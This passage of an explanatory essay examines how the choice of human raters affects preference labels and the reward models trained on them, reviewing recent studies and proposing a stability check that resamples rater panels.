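- All the results rest on one random choice of five raters. There are about 216 million other ways to pick five people from 123, and Kadekodi and colleagues report no test of whether another five would have given the same order of methods.
- The classifier was BERT-Mini, a very small language model, and its task was to predict a label. Nobody trained a reward model or a chatbot.
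- The selective labels did not have the method's usual guarantee, because Kadekodi and colleagues counted only raters who gave the two conversations different labels.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, changed the panel more directly by filtering out raters who seemed inconsistent. They used *PluriHarms* (2026), a data set in which 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 prompts was on a scale from 0 to 100. To measure consistency, they compared how much each rater's scores varied within groups of prompts on the same theme, such as self-harm or privacy, with how much they varied within random groups. They then repeatedly drew separate panels of five from all the raters, the more consistent half and the less consistent half. They called a prompt harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50.

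The majority label flipped on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%) when panels were drawn from the more consistent half of the raters instead of from all of them, and on 11 (7%) when they were drawn from the less consistent half. The paper's summary gives 18.6% for the effect of filtering out inconsistent raters, which does not match 17 of 150 but is close to 28 of 150 (18.7%), the sum of the two counts.

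The more consistent half of the raters also gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, so filtering by consistency selects for strictness too. A rater's scores may vary within a theme because its prompts can range from harmless to dangerous, though Ghafouri and colleagues treat the variation as a sign that some raters had no settled view. By this measure, a rater who distinguishes carefully between the prompts will look less consistent than one who gives them all the same high score. Comparing these halves with random halves of the panel would also help, because any split will flip some borderline prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of such filtering on reward models is still an open question.

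In the closest experiment to a full test, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained language models on different people's ratings. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, they asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate 1,761 chatbot responses, with about three raters for each response. They combined the ratings in five ways, used DPO to train seven models on them, and had a language model score the toxicity of the trained models' outputs.

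| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| All ratings, kept separate | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| First rater only | −0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating worked about 50% better than taking the majority. This may be partly because it leaves more data to train on, since there were 5,475 toxicity ratings but only 1,761 responses. The amount of data cannot be the whole explanation, because the average rating did almost as well with one label per response. Using only the responses on which all raters agreed did poorly, but that result is less informative because raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the responses, which left only about 260 for training.

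Ali and colleagues also trained separate models on ratings from different groups. Models trained on women's ratings had toxicity scores 0.035 lower than models trained on men's. Emotional awareness scores differed by 0.049 between models trained on liberals' and conservatives' ratings, and by 0.046 between models trained on White and Black participants' ratings. So the choice of raters affects what a model learns, although these effects were smaller than the difference between using majority labels and using separate ratings.

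The results do not show how much of this difference would appear with any change of raters. All seven models learned from the same women and the same men, so their agreement is weak evidence that other women and men would have given the same result. Training models on random halves of the panel would provide a baseline. Raters within each group also disagreed a great deal, so two random halves might produce noticeably different models.

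A stability test requires redrawing the raters at random, fitting a real reward model each time, and comparing the language models trained with those reward models. Few experiments from 2025 or 2026 do all three. Liu and colleagues describe valid measures of uncertainty for reward models as largely an open problem, and list how errors grow during training among the field's most important unanswered questions.

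### A stable reward can overrule the same people every time

Even a perfect result on such a test would show only that a similar panel would produce a similar reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises high-school students on paying for college. Most of its users come from wealthy families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US program for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which helps most users slightly and hurts the poorer ones badly.

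Suppose 80% of 10,000 raters are wealthy and vote against mentioning the grant, and the other 20% vote for it. No realistic resample would reverse this majority, but the reward goes against the preference of the same 2,000 people on every prompt about the grant. If mentioning it makes each wealthy student 1 unit worse off and each poorer student 10 units better off, the average student gains 1.2 units from the answer that the reward model scores lower. The comparisons show which answer each rater prefers but not how much it matters to them.

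Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest another source of error that averaging would not remove. Raters who work under constant stress may come to prefer certain kinds of answers, such as those that offer immediate emotional validation. If the stress persists, it pushes many votes in the same direction, so a larger panel recruited in the same way would not help, and resampling workers from the same workplace would not reveal the bias. This is a hypothesis, and they did not train a model to test it.

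A single reward also hides disagreement among raters. *PEBS* (2026) points out that a reward model trained on pooled ratings fits an average rater who may not resemble any real one. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a method that estimates a range of possible scores for each response instead of one number. They tested it on data that mixed votes for helpful answers with votes for harmless ones, and it identified the responses on which the two goals conflicted.

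An unstable order can also be harmless, for example when raters find two responses equally good. But nearly equal rewards do not prove this. A and B have almost the same reward on the 52-rater panel, yet two thirds of the raters prefer A. Anyone who wants to dismiss a reversal as unimportant should first check the direct votes between the two responses.

### A check for reward models

The earlier procedure for rankings needs two additions here. Training a neural network involves chance, so rewards differ somewhat between runs even when the raters stay the same. And a reversal matters more when the reward gap is large, because the trained model will act on a large gap more strongly. A suitable measure is

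weighted reversal rate = sum of the reward gaps for reversed pairs ÷ sum of the reward gaps for all pairs,

where both sums use the gaps from the full panel and include only pairs of responses to the same prompt. When the three raters leave the 52-rater panel, the rate is 60%, against 67% without weights, because the pair that kept its order had a fairly large gap.

The check itself could go as follows:

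1. Keep every vote along with an identifier for the rater. Ask each rater some questions twice, because redrawing raters does not show how much one person's answers vary. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of the items, with at least 20 others in between. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 project.
2. Fit the reward model several times to the full data, changing only the random seed. The weighted reversal rate between these runs is the baseline.
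3. Fit it again to about 20 resampled panels of whole raters, with the same settings. Score the same set of new prompts and responses each time, and compare the weighted reversal rate with the baseline.
4. Generate a fixed set of responses to each prompt and let every reward model pick its favorite. Record how often the pick changes. This shows the effect of strong optimization without the cost of training a language model.
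5. Show the original and changed picks to raters who were not on the panel. If they have no clear preference, the instability probably does little harm.
6. Train language models on two or three of the rewards that differ most, using the planned β, and compare their answers to the same prompts. Train a second model on the full-panel reward with another seed, to see how far two models differ by chance.
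7. As with tiered rankings, count how often the reward overrules each known group of raters.

Using the same prompts throughout matters because a tester who changes both the prompts and the raters cannot tell which caused a reversal. *Poolwise* compared five language models by their average reward on different mixes of prompts, and the order differed from the one on the full set in up to 12 of 20 cases, depending on the reward model.

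The resampled rewards can also help with training. Liu and colleagues describe methods that average several reward models, or that subtract a penalty from a response's reward when its estimate is uncertain. If the reward models come from different panels, the penalty applies to responses whose reward depends on who rated them. Comparing reward models that differ only in their random seed cannot reveal this dependence, because they are all trained on the same votes.
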